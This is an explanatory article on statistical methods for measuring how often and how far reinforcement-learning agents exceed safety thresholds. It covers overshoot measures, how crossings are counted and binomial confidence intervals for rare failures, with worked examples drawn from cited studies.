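# Measuring How Often and How Far Reinforcement-Learning Agents Exceed a Safety Threshold

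## Agents, thresholds and the two figures

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a simulated robot body, a building's heating system or a computer game, and receives a numerical reward for what happens. It gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its actions from its observations. In most modern systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights.

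Reinforcement-learning agents often need to stay within safety limits as well as earn reward. A walking robot should stay below some speed, and a program that chooses drug doses should keep a patient's blood chemistry within bounds. To check this, researchers run each trained agent many times, measure the relevant quantity, and commonly report two figures, the percentage of runs in which the quantity exceeded its limit and the average amount by which it did so. Both are easy to compute, but readers can infer too much from them when failures are rare. For example, 3% of 500 runs is only fifteen runs, and most of those may come from a single agent.

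### Training, evaluation and seeds

An episode is one run from start to finish, and what ends it depends on the task. In examples from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot's episode ends when the robot reaches its goal or falls, and a drone's episode ends when time runs out, the battery dies or the mission is complete.

The policy changes throughout training, which can take thousands of episodes, so a count of failures during training mixes the behaviour of many different policies. For an evaluation episode, researchers switch learning off and run the finished policy. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) treats performance during and after training as separate measurements, and the two can differ widely. In *The Emergence of Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training stopped once an agent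 had succeeded in 16 of its latest 20 episodes. Three agents on each of three tasks met this criterion. With weights frozen and new random numbers, they then succeeded in 50 of 60 episodes on one task but only 36 and 29 of 60 on the other two. The stopping rule alone would produce some of that drop, since a policy that succeeds 60% of the time will eventually succeed in 16 of 20 consecutive episodes.

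Training also uses random numbers, for the network's initial weights and for the actions the agent tries out. The computer generates them from a starting number called the training seed. Changing only the seed produces a different agent, so a training method is better thought of as a source of agents than as a single agent. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of robot arms that learn by imitation rather than from reward, an agent trained with one seed reached the ball in 7 of 10 episodes, while another trained by the same method with a different seed reached it in 2 of 20.

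### The monitored quantity and its threshold

During an episode, researchers track a number, called the monitored quantity, and compare it with a limit, called the safety threshold. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) monitors a simulated patient's blood lactate, with a threshold of 4.0 millimoles per litre. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) has an agent balance a pole on a moving cart and treats any tilt beyond 9° as unsafe. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a collection of simulated robot tasks, includes a speed limit and a low ceiling that a humanoid must stay under. The quantity can also build up over time. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) adds up a cost for unsafe moments and compares the episode's total with a budget of 25.

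A crossing occurs when the monitored quantity moves from the safe side of the threshold to the unsafe side. An episode counts as failed if it has at least one crossing. The overshoot of a failed episode is the largest amount by which the quantity exceeded the threshold. A patient whose lactate peaks at 5.5, for example, has an overshoot of 1.5. Overshoot depends on the rules of the simulation as well as on the policy. In the pole task, the simulation ends the episode once the tilt passes 12°, so the overshoot can hardly exceed 3° whatever the agent does.

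### Why a finished agent still fails at random

An agent with fixed weights can pass in some episodes and fail in others, because chance enters each episode at several points. The starting situation varies, with obstacles in new places or a patient in a different condition. The environment may be noisy, so that the same action in the same situation has different results. The policy may also be random by design. *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025), on the control of heating and cooling, gives the standard distinction between a deterministic policy, which maps each situation to one action, and a stochastic policy, which assigns probabilities to actions, from which the agent draws.

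Tetteh and Fleming removed the randomness in the actions during evaluation by always taking the policy's average action, but outcomes still varied greatly from episode to episode. On a box-pushing task, agents trained with their method had a mean cost of 20, inside the budget of 25, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 204. In *Let's Play Again* (2019), Clary, Foley and colleagues found wide variation even in Atari games without the random action repeats that researchers often add. They played 100 games with each trained agent, and the scores on Breakout covered nearly the whole range possible in the first level.

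An agent's true failure rate is the share of episodes that would fail if the evaluation ran forever. An actual evaluation can only estimate this rate, because it runs a finite number of episodes.

### The figures in symbols

Suppose researchers run *n* evaluation episodes and *k* of them fail. Write *S* for the sum of all the overshoots, with safe episodes adding zero. Then:

- failure rate: *p* = *k* / *n* (times 100, the failure percentage)
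- mean overshoot: *m* = *S* / *k*
- expected excess: *e* = *S* / *n*

Mean overshoot averages over failed episodes only, expected excess over all episodes. The number of failures cancels when one multiplies the first two figures:

*p* × *m* = (*k* / *n*) × (*S* / *k*) = *S* / *n* = *e*

If no episode fails, expected excess is zero and mean overshoot does not exist, because there is nothing to average.

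Tetteh and Fleming use an example to show what these figures add to a plain average. A hypothetical policy incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well below the budget of 25. But its failure percentage is 10%, its mean overshoot is 75 and its expected excess is 7.5.

Papers differ in how they name and define these quantities. The "unsafe episode rate" of Lim and colleagues is a failure rate. Their "risk severity" is similar to expected excess, but it averages over time steps rather than episodes and starts counting at 7° instead of 9°.

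*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a "violation rate" and a "violation magnitude" that match failure percentage and mean overshoot, though it counts training episodes and monitors total cost. Some of its reported numbers do not fit the definition. For one method on a simulated driving task with a threshold of 25, it gives a violation rate of 74.24%, a magnitude of 21.90 and an average cost of 44.84. Since each episode's cost is at most 25 plus its overshoot, the average cost is at most 25 plus the expected excess. If 21.90 were the mean overshoot, the expected excess would be about 16.3 and the average cost could be at most about 41.3, below the reported 44.84. (Averaging over the paper's five seeds could raise that limit by less than one.) If 21.90 is already the expected excess, the limit is 46.9 and the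 numbers fit. The magnitudes therefore look like averages over all episodes, which would put the mean overshoot nearer 29.5. Mistaking such an average for the mean overshoot is tolerable at a failure rate of 74%, but at 3% it would understate the mean overshoot by a factor of 33.

### An invented example

The running example uses invented numbers. Researchers train five agents by the same method, each with a different seed, and evaluate each agent for 100 episodes. Overshoots are in the units of the monitored quantity.

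| Training seed | Episodes | Failed episodes | Overshoots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | none |
| 3 | 100 | 9 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 27 |
| 4 | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 100 | 3 | 1, 4, 5 |
| All | 500 | 15 | sum 60 |

The failure percentage is 15/500, or 3.0%. The mean overshoot is 60/15, or 4.0. The expected excess is 60/500, or 0.12, which equals the failure percentage times the mean overshoot (0.03 × 4.0).

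An evaluation of this size is not unusual. Most of Tetteh and Fleming's results use three seeds with 100 episodes each. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has one of the larger evaluations, with ten seeds and 1,000 episodes per seed.

The example also shows why mean overshoot is a poor guide on its own. Suppose a better training method prevented every failure with an overshoot of 1 or 2 and left the rest unchanged. Nine of the fifteen failures would disappear, and the failure percentage would fall to 1.2%. Mean overshoot would rise from 4.0 to about 7.7, because only the worse failures would remain in the average. Expected excess would fall from 0.12 to 0.092, as it should when agents become safer.

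### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

If the researchers ran another 500 episodes with the same five agents, they would probably get a different number of failures, such as 11 or 19 instead of 15. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies between such repeats. For a simple average of AI test results, NIST, the US standards agency, uses the textbook formula, which divides the standard deviation of the individual results by the square root of their number. When each result is either "failed" or "safe", the standard deviation is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the failure rate. Here it is about 0.17, and dividing by the square root of 500 gives a standard error of 0.76 percentage points.

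A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. The simplest 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which here gives 1.5% to 4.5%.

The "95%" describes the method used to build the range, not this one range. If a thousand teams each repeated the whole study and built an interval the same way, about 950 of the intervals would contain the true value, provided the method works as labelled. The share that actually do is the method's coverage. If the method's assumptions fail, its coverage may be only 80%, and a reader could not tell this from the printed interval. The range of 1.5% to 4.5% assumes that the 500 episodes are independent draws from one common failure rate, and that there are enough failures for the simple method to work.

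There are three separate reasons for doubt about the figures in the example: few failures, few seeds and one extreme overshoot.

The 500 episodes contain only 15 failures, and one failure more or less changes the percentage by 0.2 points. The difficulty is clearest when the count is zero. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026) reports that none of 40 runs ended unsafely, but an agent with a true failure rate of 3% would get through 40 episodes without a failure about 30% of the time. The count alone is therefore weak evidence of safety, although the method provides further evidence by restricting the agent to controllers designed to be safe.

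The number of seeds is smaller still. Nine of the 15 failures come from seed 3, and without that agent the failure percentage would be 1.5%. All 500 observations help estimate how often these five agents fail, which is what someone planning to deploy them wants to know. But someone who plans to train a new agent by the same method has only five observations to go on, one per agent.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report on language-model tests, describes the same issue with test questions. Its intervals widen when the questions are treated as a sample from a larger pool. Agreement between a few seeds is also weak evidence, because it can happen by chance. On two of Tomilin and colleagues' tasks, such agreement made the interval from three seeds narrower than the interval from twenty.

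The overshoot of 27 is one of fifteen failures, so it barely affects the failure percentage, but it accounts for 27 of the 60 units of total overshoot. Had that episode stayed safe, the failure percentage would have fallen from 3.0% to 2.8%, mean overshoot from 4.0 to about 2.4, and expected excess from 0.12 to 0.066. A single such episode in 500 is very weak evidence of how often an overshoot of that size occurs, or whether a larger one is possible.

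## What counts as a crossing

Before researchers can compute a failure percentage, they have to turn each episode into a count, and there are several ways to do it. Take an invented episode in which a robot has a speed limit of 10. The simulator records these speeds over 20 time steps, with the unsafe ones in bold:

8, 9, **11**, **12**, 9, **11**, 8, 7, 8, 9, 8, 9, **13**, **14**, **12**, 9, 8, 7, 8, 8

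The robot is too fast at six time steps and makes three crossings, at the third, sixth and thirteenth steps. By the definition used so far, it has one failed episode, with an overshoot of 4. A researcher could truthfully report one, three or six violations, or add any of these counts to a running total for a whole training run.

### One name, several units

Papers use all of these units, sometimes under the same name. In *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a "violation rate" is an average over all time steps. In *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026), it is the share of evaluation episodes (100 by default) with at least one violation. Zhang and colleagues count training episodes instead.

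Measures with other names also differ in what they count. The "violation frequency" in *CSPO* (2026) is the share of training epochs (rounds of data collection and updating) whose average cost is over the limit, excluding the first 30% of training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) reports a running total of violations over 500,000 training steps instead of a rate. A figure therefore can't be compared with others unless its unit is given. For example, an agent that violates the limit in 3% of episodes could be fairly careful, but one that violates it in 3% of time steps could fail in nearly every episode.

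The failure rate also depends on how many limits are counted. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* counts an episode as safe only if every state satisfies every constraint, so its failure rate is at least as high as the rate for any single constraint. In *Suppression Patching*, agents trained with the standard method SAC broke the speed limit at 0.1% of time steps, the tilt limit at 43% and the hip-velocity limit at 53%, so at least 53% of time steps broke one or more limits.

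A further option is to count violations per opportunity. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested robot-control models on kitchen and tabletop tasks, and divided the number of violations by the number of times a safety rule applied. A rule about safe release, for example, applies whenever the robot lets go of something. This matters because a robot that does very little has few chances to break a rule. Collisions and bad contacts were the most common problem by raw count, but on the larger set of tasks they were about as likely per opportunity as unstable releases, which had far fewer chances to occur. Contamination from raw food was the worst problem by duration, because that violation lasts until the robot cleans up.

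### Tolerance and repeat violations

Researchers may also ignore small or brief excursions. In the speed example, a tolerance of 1 above the limit would reduce the three crossings to two, and ignoring excursions shorter than three steps would leave only one. Huang and colleagues use short time windows of this kind to filter out momentary noise in the simulator. This filtering is reasonable, but readers need to know how wide the tolerance was, because a wider one lowers the failure percentage without making the agent safer.

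To count repeat violations, a monitor needs a rule for when each one ends. By default, each formal monitor in *SafeManip* can record only one violation per episode. If a robot's grip becomes unstable, for example, the monitor enters a "violated" state and stays there until the episode ends, so it cannot register whether the robot recovers its grip, how long that takes or whether the grip slips again. Huang and colleagues therefore add a recovery condition to each rule. Once the robot meets that condition, the monitor resets and can count another violation.

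A one-shot monitor is good enough for a failure percentage, but useless for counting excursions or measuring how long they last.

### Episodes that end early

Many simulators end an episode when something goes wrong. If the speed example had stopped at the first crossing, the record would show one unsafe step instead of six, and an overshoot of 1 instead of 4. Statisticians call it censoring when recording stops before the event being measured has ended. The episode still counts as failed, so the failure percentage doesn't change, but mean overshoot and any count of unsafe steps come out too low.

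Episodes that end early for another reason can also distort the failure percentage. A robot that falls over at the second step has no chance to exceed its speed limit, so the episode counts as safe. An agent that often falls early can therefore have a low failure percentage.

The rules for ending an episode differ even between standard simulated robots. In the benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues, an episode with the two-legged Walker2d ends if its torso leaves a permitted range of height and angle, but a HalfCheetah episode never ends early. *CAPSULE* (2026) links the same difference to its violation counts, because unsafe Walker episodes often stop early while HalfCheetah episodes continue and accumulate more violations. A higher count for HalfCheetah is therefore not evidence that its agents are more dangerous.

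Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found this problem when comparing training methods on a one-legged hopping robot. Early in training, TRPO-Lag looked safer than SAC-LB because it had lower costs per episode. But its episodes were also much shorter, so it had less time to accumulate costs. Reporting episode length alongside the violation count would at least alert readers to this difference.

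### From time steps to episodes

Converting a per-step rate into a failure rate is simple if the steps are independent. Suppose each step has probability *q* of being unsafe, whatever happened before. The probability that one step is safe is 1 − *q*, and the probability that all *T* steps of an episode are safe is (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *T* times. The episode fails in every other case, so the failure rate is

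*p* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*T*

With *q* = 0.0003, or 3 unsafe steps in 10,000, an episode of 100 steps fails 3% of the time and an episode of 1,000 steps fails 26% of the time. The same per-step rate can therefore look excellent or alarming, depending on episode length.

But steps are rarely independent. A robot that is too fast now will probably still be too fast a hundredth of a second later. Suppose 1% of steps are unsafe and each episode has 1,000 steps, so an average episode contains ten unsafe steps. If steps were independent, practically every episode would fail. If unsafe steps came in runs of 50, there would be one run for every five episodes on average, and about 18% of episodes would fail. If each episode were either entirely safe or entirely unsafe, just 1% would fail.

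If we don't know how the unsafe steps are arranged, we can only say that the failure rate for episodes of equal length is at least *q* and at most *q* × *T*. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) give the upper limit in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It holds for any pattern of correlation because each failed episode contains at least one unsafe step, so there cannot be more failed episodes than unsafe steps. The upper limit is only informative when *q* × *T* is well below 1, and in the example it is 10.

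### Runs of unsafe steps

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare and extreme events, has tools for this. Hydrologists and climate scientists face the same difficulty, because a day of extreme rain often follows another. Healy, Antoniano-Villalobos and colleagues (2026), in *A lightweight framework for characterising extreme precipitation events in climate ensembles*, use a common method called run declustering, which groups nearby exceedances into a single event:

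1. Choose a run length, such as three observations.
2. Put two exceedances in the same cluster if fewer than three consecutive safe observations lie between them.
3. Keep only the highest value of each cluster.

In the speed example, only one safe step separates the first two crossings, so they belong to the same cluster. Six safe steps then pass before the third crossing, which starts a new cluster. The two clusters have peaks of 12 and 14.

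The extremal index, written *θ*, is one divided by the average cluster size. For example, six unsafe steps in two clusters give an average size of 3 and an index of 1/3. An index of 1 means that exceedances occur one at a time, and values near 0 mean that they occur in long runs. In the rainfall simulations, Healy and colleagues found an average cluster size of 1.686 days, which makes the index about 0.59.

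The index corrects the formula for independent steps. *On maxima of stationary fields* (2018) gives the general result, in which *θ* multiplies the number of observations. For an episode of *T* steps, this becomes approximately

*p* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^(*θT*)

For the runs of 50 above, *θ* is 1/50, so 1,000 steps carry as much risk as 20 independent ones. The formula gives 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%, as before.

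Estimating the index takes some judgement because the result is sensitive to the run length, as *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) points out. In the speed example, a run length of one gives three clusters and a run length of seven gives one. *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) describes an alternative, which is to cut the data into blocks and divide the number of blocks with an exceedance by the total number of exceedances. Episodes make natural blocks. If 15 episodes failed and contained 300 unsafe steps between them, the estimate would be 15/300, or 0.05.

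An evaluation that records whole episodes can find its failure percentage without the index, by counting the failures. The index is more useful for predicting how often longer episodes would fail. In the example with runs of 50, episodes of 5,000 steps should fail about 63% of the time. That prediction assumes the danger stays roughly constant throughout an episode. It would be badly wrong for a robot that is only at risk while getting up off the floor.

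### A low rate per step and a high rate per episode

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) illustrates how much the unit matters. The agents learn to play Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers resources and fights creatures. In the main task, killing a harmless creature such as a cow counts as a violation, even though it is an easy way to get food.

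The researchers compared several ways of discouraging kills. One method subtracts a weighted penalty for each kill from the game reward. A second, called Lagrangian, adjusts the penalty during training to keep the average number of kills below a target. A third allows one kill per episode, and the agent loses nearly all credit for its game score if it exceeds that limit. The researchers trained each method with three seeds. For evaluation, they ran 64 copies of the game for 4,096 steps per agent, which produced about 2,400 complete episodes for each version of a method. Kills during evaluation carried no penalty and did not end the episode.

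The table compares three versions with similar game scores.

| Training method | Violations per step | Episodes with at least one | Episodes with more than one | Average in worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode budget | 0.0017 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian | 0.0016 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted penalty | 0.0030 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The violation rate is only 0.0017 per step, but episodes are long enough that over half of them contain a violation. The three agents each ran for 64 × 4,096 steps, and together they completed 2,400 episodes, so an episode averages about 328 steps.

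The choice of limit changes which method looks safer. The Lagrangian method fails in fewer episodes than the per-episode budget method if no kills are acceptable (48% against 56%), but in more if one kill is acceptable (1.3% against 0.4%). The second result is unsurprising because the budget method allows exactly one kill per episode.

The paper's tables appear to give different values for the budget method's share of episodes with at least one violation. The table comparing the three methods lists 0.48, but a second table lists 0.56 for the budget method and 0.48 for the Lagrangian. The other results support 0.56. At 0.0017 violations per step, a 328-step episode has 0.56 violations on average, and since almost no episode has more than one, about 56% of episodes must have exactly one. A share of 48% would require a rate of about 0.0015. The 0.48 in the first table therefore probably belongs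 in the Lagrangian's row, which would make this a layout error.

These results also show that correlation can raise the failure rate as well as lower it. If steps were independent, a rate of 0.0017 would produce violations in only 43% of episodes. The real figure is higher because the agent nearly always stops after one kill, which spreads the violations over more episodes. The extremal index cannot describe this pattern because it never exceeds 1 and so can only adjust the failure rate downwards.

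Singh and colleagues had to build their own detector to get these counts because Craftax's built-in achievement flags record only whether the player has killed a given type of creature during the episode. An agent that killed five cows would register one kill. The flags would have been adequate for the "at least one" column, but many over-budget episodes would have been counted as compliant. The new detector compares the game before and after each step and counts every creature killed, although it misses a kill if another creature appears in the same memory slot within that step.

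The researchers found a larger gap on a second task, where a violation meant cutting more than eight units of wood. The budget method had more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for a Lagrangian version with a similar score. They consider this weaker evidence, partly because training collapsed for one seed.

### Limits on a moment and limits on a total

A safety requirement can limit a total, such as one kill per episode, or apply at every moment, as a speed limit does. Wachi and colleagues describe seven common ways to write a safety requirement, which differ on this point and on whether the requirement covers the average episode, most episodes or all of them. One of these, the joint chance constraint, caps the failure rate, meaning the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step, but it is hard to train for directly. One of the most popular caps the expected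 total cost per episode, where each unsafe step adds to the cost.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a well-chosen cap on expected cost can guarantee a cap on the probability of failure, but that the two are not equivalent. Suppose each unsafe step adds 1 to an episode's cost. If the expected cost is at most 0.03, at most 3% of episodes can fail. But an agent that fails in 3% of episodes, with 50 unsafe steps each time, has an expected cost of 1.5, fifty times the cap.

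The cap is usually much looser than that. In their CRAX benchmark, Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average cost per episode is below 25. Their summary table gives a method called PPOLag a safety score of 96%, which means that its average cost was below 25 in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty level. Individual episodes could still go far over 25, so the score doesn't imply a failure rate of 4%.

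What a cost of 25 amounts to depends on the formula. CRAX uses three main types:

- **Binary:** *c* = *w* if the speed *v* is above the limit *τ*, and 0 otherwise.
- **Hinge:** *c* = *w* × max(0, *v* − *τ*).
- **Quadratic:** *c* = *β* × max(0, 1 − *d*/*r*)², where *d* is the distance from a robot's foot to the centre of a hazard and *r* is the hazard's radius.

The constants *w* and *β* set the scale. The speed task uses the binary formula by default and the hinge formula optionally. The task with a low ceiling uses the hinge formula divided by a further constant. The quadratic formula applies to a walking task with hazard zones on the path. For each zone, the benchmark computes the cost from the foot that is deepest in it. It then sums these costs and adds another for a fall. Stepping a tenth of the way into a zone adds a cost of 0.01*β*, and stepping halfway in adds 0.25*β*.

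In the speed example with *w* = 1, the binary formula gives a total of 6, the number of unsafe steps. The hinge formula gives 13, the sum of the excesses. Squaring each excess and summing the results, which is similar to the quadratic formula, gives 35. With a limit of 25, the episode is safe under the first two formulas and unsafe under the third.

### Violations during training

A method that produces safe agents may still be dangerous during training, which matters if the training takes place on a real robot. Tomilin and colleagues measure this danger with "cumulative violation". At regular points in training, they take the agent's average episode cost *C* and compute max(0, *C* − *d*), where *d* is the limit of 25. Despite the measure's name, they average this excess over the whole of training rather than adding it up, and then divide by *d*. A score of 0.5 means the excess averaged 12.5.

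The results differ markedly from those for finished agents. On the task of moving a humanoid forward under a speed limit, four methods ended training below the cost limit of 25, but three had exceeded it during training. One of these, P3O, had an average excess of more than 25, so its cost over all of training averaged more than double the cost limit.

The measure compares the average across episodes with the limit, so safe episodes can offset those that exceed it. The hypothetical policy in Tetteh and Fleming's example would score zero, even though a tenth of its episodes go far over the limit.

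### Brief and prolonged violations

Eckel and colleagues had earlier tried to distinguish a few long excursions from many short ones. In their example, two agents enter a forbidden zone and accumulate similar total costs, but one stays inside for up to 8 consecutive steps and the other for no more than 3. They consider the long stay more harmful and less useful for learning where the boundary lies.

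Their measure is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. For each episode, they divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the episode's length. In the speed example this is 3/20, or 0.15. They then take the highest value in each batch of training episodes and average these over many batches, optionally using only the worst batches (a form of CVaR, the average of the worst cases).

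EMCC can distinguish between methods that score the same on the usual count of unsafe steps. On one navigation task, CPO and WCSAC were both unsafe in 11% of training steps. In the final third of training, EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, so WCSAC's violations lasted much longer.

An agent with a low EMCC can still be unsafe. On the same task, TRPO-Lag had the lowest EMCC in the final third, 0.19, because its agents took a short, direct route through the forbidden zone. Their final cost was 9, over the limit of 5. EMCC also does not measure how far the quantity exceeds its threshold.

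A further problem with comparing EMCC between methods is that the batches for TRPO-Lag and CPO contained at least ten episodes, whereas those for SAC-LB and WCSAC contained only one. The highest of ten values tends to be larger than a single value, even if the agents behave identically. This makes CPO's result more convincing, since it scored lower despite the disadvantage. But it weakens the researchers' conclusion about the hopping robot, where they used EMCC to correct for episodes that ended early. TRPO-Lag scored 0.85 in the first third of training and SAC-LB 0.76, and the difference in batch size alone might account for the gap.

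## How precisely a low failure percentage can be known for one trained agent

Once researchers have defined a failure, they can summarize an evaluation of one agent as *k* failures in *n* episodes. The mathematics is simplest when the episodes are independent, meaning that the outcome of one gives no information about the outcome of another. The invented example has five agents, whose failure rates may differ, but suppose for now that all 500 episodes, including the 15 failures, came from one agent.

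### Failures matter more than episodes

Score each episode 1 if it fails and 0 if it is safe, and let *p* be the agent's true failure rate. The average score is then *p*. A failed episode lies 1 − *p* above this average and a safe one lies *p* below it, so the variance of a single score (the average squared distance) is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

The variances of independent scores add up, so the number of failures in *n* episodes has a variance of *np*(1 − *p*). Statisticians call the distribution of this number binomial. Taking the square root and dividing by *n* gives the formula used earlier for the standard error:

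SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For rare failures it helps to compare the error with the rate itself. An error of one percentage point is minor if the true rate is 30% and serious if it is 1%. Dividing the standard error by *p* gives the relative standard error:

SE / *p* = √((1 − *p*) / (*np*))

When the failure probability *p* is small, the relative standard error of the estimated failure rate over *n* episodes is roughly 1/√(*np*), where *np* is the expected number of failures. Running more episodes therefore reduces the relative error only by raising the expected number of failures. With 15 expected failures, the relative standard error is about 25%, whether they come from 500 episodes at a rate of 3% or from 50,000 episodes at 0.03%.

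The table shows how many episodes it takes to bring the relative standard error down to 10%.

| True failure rate | Episodes needed | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 230 | 70 |
| 3% | 3,200 | 97 |
| 0.3% | 33,000 | 100 |
| 0.03% | 333,000 | 100 |

Even with 3,200 episodes, a 95% interval around a failure rate of 3% would run from about 2.4% to 3.6%. Halving its width would take four times as many episodes.

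Rules of thumb for ordinary success rates are a poor guide for low failure rates. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, suggests about 100 real trials for reporting a single rate, because the interval then extends at most ten percentage points either side. The interval is widest at a rate of 50%. At 3% it extends only 3.3 points either side, but this is more than the rate itself.

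### Four ways to build an interval

The range of 1.5% to 4.5% given earlier for the example is a Wald interval, the standard textbook kind. Its standard error is calculated from the estimated failure percentage, so if an evaluation happens to contain too few failures, the estimate is too low and the interval is also too narrow.

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this by testing every possible true rate. It calculates the standard error that each candidate rate would imply, and keeps the candidate if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. For example, a candidate of 4.7% is outside the Wald interval, but it implies a standard error of 0.95 percentage points. The observed 3.0% is only 1.8 standard errors away, so the Wilson interval includes 4.7%. A candidate of 1.6% is inside the Wald interval, but it implies a standard error of 0.56 points. The observed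 rate is then 2.5 standard errors away, so the Wilson interval excludes 1.6%.

There is no need to test the candidates one by one, because the two end points solve a quadratic equation. With *z* = 1.96, the solution is

centre = (*k* + *z*²/2) / (*n* + *z*²)

half-width = *z* / (*n* + *z*²) × √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + *z*²/4)

Since *z*² is nearly 4, the centre is about equal to the failure rate after adding two failures and two safe episodes to the data. In the example, this rate is 17/504, or 3.4%, and the interval runs from 1.8% to 4.9%.

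Both methods so far rely on a normal approximation, whereas the Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which 15 or fewer failures in 500 episodes would have a probability of 2.5%, which is 4.9%. Its lower limit is the rate at which 15 or more failures would have that probability, which is 1.7%. The method's coverage is never below 95%, whatever the true rate. It is usually higher, because the number of failures has to be a whole number and the method rounds in the cautious direction.

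The Jeffreys interval comes from a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing beliefs about the failure rate before seeing any data, and updates it to a posterior distribution. Beta distributions are convenient priors because Beta(*a*, *b*) can be read as *a* imaginary failures and *b* imaginary safe episodes. After *k* failures in *n* real episodes, the posterior is Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*). The Jeffreys prior is Beta(½, ½), equivalent to half an imaginary failure and half an imaginary safe episode. Removing 2.5% of the probability from each end of the posterior gives a 95% interval of 1.8% to 4.8%.

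| Method | 15 failures in 500 | 2 failures in 100 | 0 failures in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 1.5% to 4.5% | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 1.8% to 4.9% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 1.7% to 4.9% | 0.2% to 7.0% | 0% to 3.6% |
| Jeffreys | 1.8% to 4.8% | 0.4% to 6.3% | 0% to 2.5% |

With 15 failures, the choice of interval method hardly matters. But the Wald interval is plainly wrong for two failures, where it includes negative rates, and for none, where it implies complete certainty that the rate is zero.

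### Why the Wald interval fails

Suppose an agent's true failure rate is 2% and researchers run 100 episodes. The probability of seeing no failures is 0.98^100, or 13%. When that happens, the 95% Wald interval contains only zero and misses the true rate. These cases account for almost all of its misses, and it covers the true rate only 87% of the time. Under the same conditions, the Wilson interval covers the true rate 95% of the time, and the Clopper–Pearson and Jeffreys intervals cover it 98% of the time.

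The problem persists in larger evaluations. With a true rate of 3% and 500 episodes, the Wald interval's coverage is about 92%. When the interval misses the true rate, it usually makes the agent look too safe, because it lies entirely below that rate about 7% of the time and entirely above it only 1%.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that more data does not reliably fix the Wald interval's low coverage. For a true failure rate of 0.5%, the 95% interval's coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 episodes, then drops to 79.2% at 592. It drops because an evaluation with exactly one failure in *n* episodes has a Wald upper limit of about 2.96/*n*, which is just above 0.5% at 591 episodes and just below it at 592. About 15% of evaluations have exactly one failure, and at 592 episodes their intervals no longer contain the true rate.

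Textbooks often allow the Wald interval if at least five or ten failures are expected. Brown and colleagues found that coverage can still fall to 87.5% under the five-failure rule and 92.6% under the ten-failure rule. They recommended abandoning the Wald interval and using the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40. For larger samples they suggested the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two failures and two safe episodes to the data and then applies the Wald formula, because it is simple and performs about as well as the other two. At very low failure rates, though, it gives a looser upper limit than Wilson. With no failures in 100 episodes, the limits are 4.6% and 3.7% respectively.

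The Wilson and Jeffreys intervals can also be inaccurate when the true failure rate is close to zero. Wilson coverage drops to about 84% when the true rate is near 0.18/*n*, or 0.035% for 500 episodes, because the lower limit is too high when exactly one episode fails. This error overstates the danger, so it is fairly harmless in a safety evaluation. The Jeffreys error is worse because it understates the danger: the upper limit is too low when no episodes fail. Brown and colleagues correct this by substituting the Clopper–Pearson limit, which would raise the 2.5% in the table to 3.6%.

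Researchers disagree more about Clopper–Pearson. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative", and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, also prefer Wilson or a Bayesian interval. But *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found in simulations that Clopper–Pearson intervals are only modestly wider, and treats the choice among methods other than Wald as a matter of taste.

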